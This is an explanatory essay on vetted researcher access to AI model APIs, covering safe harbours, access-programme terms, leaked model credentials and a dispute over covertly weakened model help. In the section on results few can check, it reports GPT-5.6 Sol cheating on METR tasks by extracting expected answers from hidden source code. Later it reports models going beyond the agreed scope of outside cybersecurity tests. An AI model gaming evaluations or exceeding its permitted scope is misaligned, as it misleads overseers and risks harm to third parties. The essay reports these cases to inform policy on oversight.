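The most serious objection to vetted access is that the company under study decides who may study it. An outside body could take over that decision, and better terms and account limits would address many other objections. Even then, fewer people could check each result than if the feature were public, and researchers couldn't be sure that their special accounts reached the same model as ordinary ones.

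### The provider chooses its own critics

A company has a reason to prefer researchers who won't embarrass it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into the company's programmes. Applicants without connections sometimes got no reply, though a backlog may be part of the reason.

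Companies could also punish researchers, because their terms of service prohibited much of this testing. Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the suspensions were fair.

Vetted access can limit what researchers publish. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a confidentiality agreement. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review, and it thinks it reasonable for companies to check for trade secrets. But it warned readers not to treat the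 evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

OpenAI's "embedded assessors", staff from four outside organisations who will examine its safety work, drew a similar complaint. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, who said only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI will also redact confidential information before the assessors publish. The company replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

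#### Letting someone else choose

Longpre and colleagues propose that universities, government bodies or civil society groups decide who gets access. Each organisation would receive its own API keys, approve researchers and be responsible for any misuse of those keys. The University of Michigan has already played a similar role for researchers studying Meta's social media data.

The proposal acknowledges that a company could choose only a few partners and exclude its critics. Longpre and colleagues would therefore have the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), an American public programme, help select the partners. Companies that won't give up the decision could at least publish their criteria, answer every applicant by a deadline and give reasons.

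The same problem arises when a company pays for its own evaluation, since the evaluator may hesitate to criticise a client. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests that leading AI companies pay into a common assessment fund. Under this proposal, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would set up the fund, so the companies would still need to let outsiders decide how to spend the money.

#### Safe harbours

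A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who test a system in good faith and follow agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues proposed two kinds. With a legal safe harbour, the company would promise not to sue these researchers under American laws against hacking and bypassing technical protections. With a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend their accounts, and would reinstate any it suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days, and stay away from other people's data.

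The protection depends on how researchers behave, so an unknown student could claim it as easily as a famous professor. But it matters who judges good faith, and in early 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to do so in their existing policies for security research. Longpre and colleagues found an appeals process at only three of the seven developers they compared. A company's promise can't protect anyone from criminal charges, and producing certain images is illegal in some places even for research.

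More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for such protection in March 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists. OpenAI extended its own safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal. In January 2026 the security company HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI testing, which helps researchers only if the company whose system they are testing adopts it. CyberScoop reports that the standard builds on a US Justice Department policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research.

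A safe harbour legally protects people outside the vetted programme who use the ordinary API to test what the approved researchers report. It doesn't enable restricted API features, so a researcher with full legal protection who sends a prefill to Claude Opus 5.5 will still get an error.

### Credits without permission or features

The best evidence on what access programmes provide is Lavinda's study. It began with 15 candidate programmes, whose public terms Lavinda saved on 19 September 2026. Lavinda dropped two general cloud-credit programmes whose pages didn't mention AI and three programmes whose deadlines had passed. AI companies ran six of the remaining ten, universities or a consortium ran three, and the last was NAIRR. Two separate coding passes, both assisted by an AI model, then classified each programme on ten points.

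| Finding | Programmes, first pass | Programmes, second pass |
|---|---|---|
| States who can apply | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Doesn't say how long access lasts | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Reports nothing about use or results | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Doesn't say who is liable for how the award is used | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Has no clear route from award to use without further action by the institution | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

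Lavinda had expected to find many hidden conditions for getting an award, but both passes found only three across all ten programmes. The terms were much vaguer about what happens after the award.

The last row of the table sounds worse than it is. The first pass found one definite obstacle, one possible obstacle and six unclear cases. The second found five possible obstacles, four unclear cases and no definite ones. The study measures agreement between the passes with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

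$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the two passes agreed, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each pass used each label. The passes agreed on this point for five of the ten programmes, and chance would have produced 31% agreement, so kappa is (0.50 − 0.31) / 0.69, or about 0.28. Perfect agreement would give 1. The result is good evidence that the terms are vague, but it doesn't show that universities block eight or nine of the programmes in practice.

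Lavinda's own award was based at the university that had not answered after 18 days. The request, which covered supervised students working only with public or unrestricted information, was still unanswered when the study came out. This case shows that a researcher can win access and still be unable to use it with a team, though one case can't show how common such delays are.

Six of the ten programmes award credits, two award user accounts, one awards computing time and one awards a mixture. Lavinda didn't record which API features came with the awards, so the study doesn't rule out that a provider grants access to log probabilities privately on request.

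The missing features and vague terms are fairly simple to fix. A provider could list the available features on its application form and turn on the ones a project needs. Lavinda recommends that programmes also record how many awards lead to any use, how long this takes, whether the institution has cleared the work, and whether the work is still going after a fixed period such as 90 days. Universities would need to publish who decides and how soon.

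### Who gets left out

Programmes open only to certain institutions exclude independent researchers, however good their work is. People without connections also risk more by working without approval. In a talk on the proposal *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said these researchers fear losing their accounts and perhaps their chances of a job at the companies they test.

Leaving vetting to governments would help people in some countries much more than others. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only one that isn't a rich country or bloc. A researcher in Brazil or Nigeria would need to find another sponsor.

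This is unfair to those researchers and makes the testing worse. Longpre and colleagues note that outside testers have found weaknesses in models' safeguards in languages with little training data. Many of the people best placed to find such flaws live in countries without a government testing institute or a university that AI companies know well.

A wider choice of sponsors would help. Longpre and colleagues want the partner network to include international academic organisations and non-profits such as EleutherAI, which could vouch for people without a university post. Students could have individual logins under a supervisor's project. Vetting fewer features would help even more. If everyone could set the temperature between 0 and 1 without a sponsor, reviewers would have more time for applications that involve prefilling. Some people will still fail an identity check or find no organisation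 willing to vouch for them.

### Results that few people can check

If only approved researchers can use a feature, most of their readers can't repeat experiments that rely on it. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows why that matters, because the result depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting the expected answer from hidden source code. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

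METR published all three figures and considered none of them robust. But a reader who suspects that METR mislabelled some attempts would need the records to check, and perhaps the model's raw reasoning, which OpenAI gave to METR but doesn't give to ordinary customers.

Publishing more of the data would partly solve this. According to a summary by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the Canadian AI Safety Institute argues for being as transparent as possible about evaluations but withholding details such as weapons-related test questions and insights into jailbreaks. Researchers studying prefilling attacks, for example, might publish the success rates but share the prefills only with other approved teams.

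Readers can use published data to catch mistakes in the analysis, but catching mistakes in the measurement requires a second team, ideally with no ties to the first, to repeat the experiment. A provider could reserve some of its approvals for replications and keep the model available until they are finished. This would be a weaker check than letting anyone try, but much better than withdrawing the feature completely, which leaves only the company's own employees able to run the experiment.

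### Stolen, shared and misused accounts

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would let a limited number of companies test Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release. Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) that people in a private online forum gained access the same day. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they used the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's evaluation contractors. Anthropic said it had no sign that the activity extended beyond the contractor's systems.

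The group reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks. But *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, a security executive, who called a leak "bound to happen". About 40 companies had access, and Lindner thought that probably meant thousands of people.

If each approved person has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of giving an outsider access, by accident or on purpose, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 4% with 40 people and about 86% with 2,000. Anyone running a large programme should therefore expect leaks and limit what an outsider could gain from each one.

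The damage from stolen access is easier to limit for API features than for a secret model. The people who reached Mythos Preview got a model that the public couldn't use, while someone who steals a researcher's log probability access gets extra information about a model that is already on sale. The provider can reduce the damage further with keys that expire, a cap on requests, and an alert when requests stop resembling the approved project. If a linguistics group submits its sentences in advance, the provider could make the key work only for those sentences, so a thief would gain almost nothing. A jailbreak study would need live monitoring instead.

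Holding partner organisations responsible for misuse gives them a reason to supervise their researchers, but also to reject anyone they don't know. Stronger security could therefore exclude even more students and independent researchers. A limited penalty, such as suspending one project instead of a whole university, would reduce the incentive to reject them.

Honest researchers can also cause harm by accident. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had gone beyond the agreed limits of cybersecurity tests run by two approved outside testers. It promised to review how it agrees on the scope of such tests, handles credentials, monitors activity and decides when to stop. Those tests used models that had lowered safeguards and could reach the internet, so reading the probabilities of a list of sentences needs far less supervision.

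### The Claude Fable 5 dispute

A dispute in June 2026 began with a restriction that users couldn't see and led to a call for a vetted programme. It concerned how much help Claude Fable 5 gave AI developers, not log probabilities, prefilling or sampling controls.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Its launch post said that a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would handle requests that classifiers linked to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, and that users would always be told when this happened. The model's 319-page safety document, called a system card, described a fourth category that the post left out. If a request aimed at developing frontier language models, for example by building systems to train them, Anthropic would make Fable less effective, using methods that could include altering the prompt or changing the model's activations. *If Claude Fable stops helping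 you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the system card as saying that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user".

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share could be much higher for those organisations. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and these each sent an average amount of traffic, Anthropic would be weakening 30% of their requests. If they sent ten times the average, the figure would be 3%.

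Researchers objected within hours, some of them to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who leads a non-profit research group, argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Others objected mainly to the secrecy. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) pointed out that users can't report a false positive they don't know about, so Anthropic would lose the complaints that had helped it improve earlier classifiers. Safety researchers whose work resembles ordinary model development couldn't tell whether the policy covered them, and some hesitated to use Fable at all.

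There was a case for keeping the safeguards secret, because a visible block shows an attacker which attempts failed, and automated jailbreak searches can learn from that. Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them, while invisible ones can be narrower and cause fewer false positives. But by 10 June it had decided to make the safeguards visible, and it apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go openly to Opus 4.8, and the API would give a reason for each refusal. The company warned that users might see more false positives as a result. One commenter reported being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine learning paper, and said the work was good enough that they would not have noticed the switch without the notice.

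The dispute shows why providers should disclose restrictions on API features. Researchers can't run some experiments under a restriction they know about, but one they don't know about can spoil their results without their noticing. If a provider ignores a temperature setting, rounds its log probabilities or stops a prefilled reply with a classifier, it should disclose this in the response. The dispute doesn't settle whether Anthropic should have restricted the help, or whether it should restore prefilling.

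Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, lost more trust in Anthropic because it restricted researchers secretly than he would have if it had done so openly. He argued in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that the company should have created a programme giving outside researchers, including academics and non-profit staff, access without the safeguards. Anthropic could verify their identities, much as banks do with customers. Lambert also argued that science can't happen inside a single company, because it advances when many independent people evaluate an idea. A vetted programme would only partly satisfy this argument, because the company would still control the conditions under which outside researchers work.

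### What better design can and can't fix

A willing provider can almost completely fix the missing features, vague terms and silent changes, and can make a stolen account much less valuable. Outside vetting and safe harbours would reduce favouritism, but a company could still retire the model or close the programme after an embarrassing result. A contract could require the company to keep both available for a fixed period, and a law could go further, though someone would still have to decide who qualifies for access.

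Vetting also works badly for unplanned research. Researchers who apply for a feature have to know what they will use it for, whereas if the feature is public, anyone with an ordinary account can try an odd idea in an afternoon. Quick approval for small exploratory projects would help, but not as much as making the feature public.

Vetted access is weakest for checking whether a provider has changed its model. If log probabilities work only on approved accounts, the provider knows which requests come from the people checking and could easily reserve the original model for them. Even an honest provider might run approved accounts on separate servers and update those servers later than the rest. Researchers could compare written replies from approved and ordinary accounts, but this often misses the small changes that log probabilities reveal. For this purpose, giving every customer a crude signal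 may be more useful than giving a precise one only to approved researchers.
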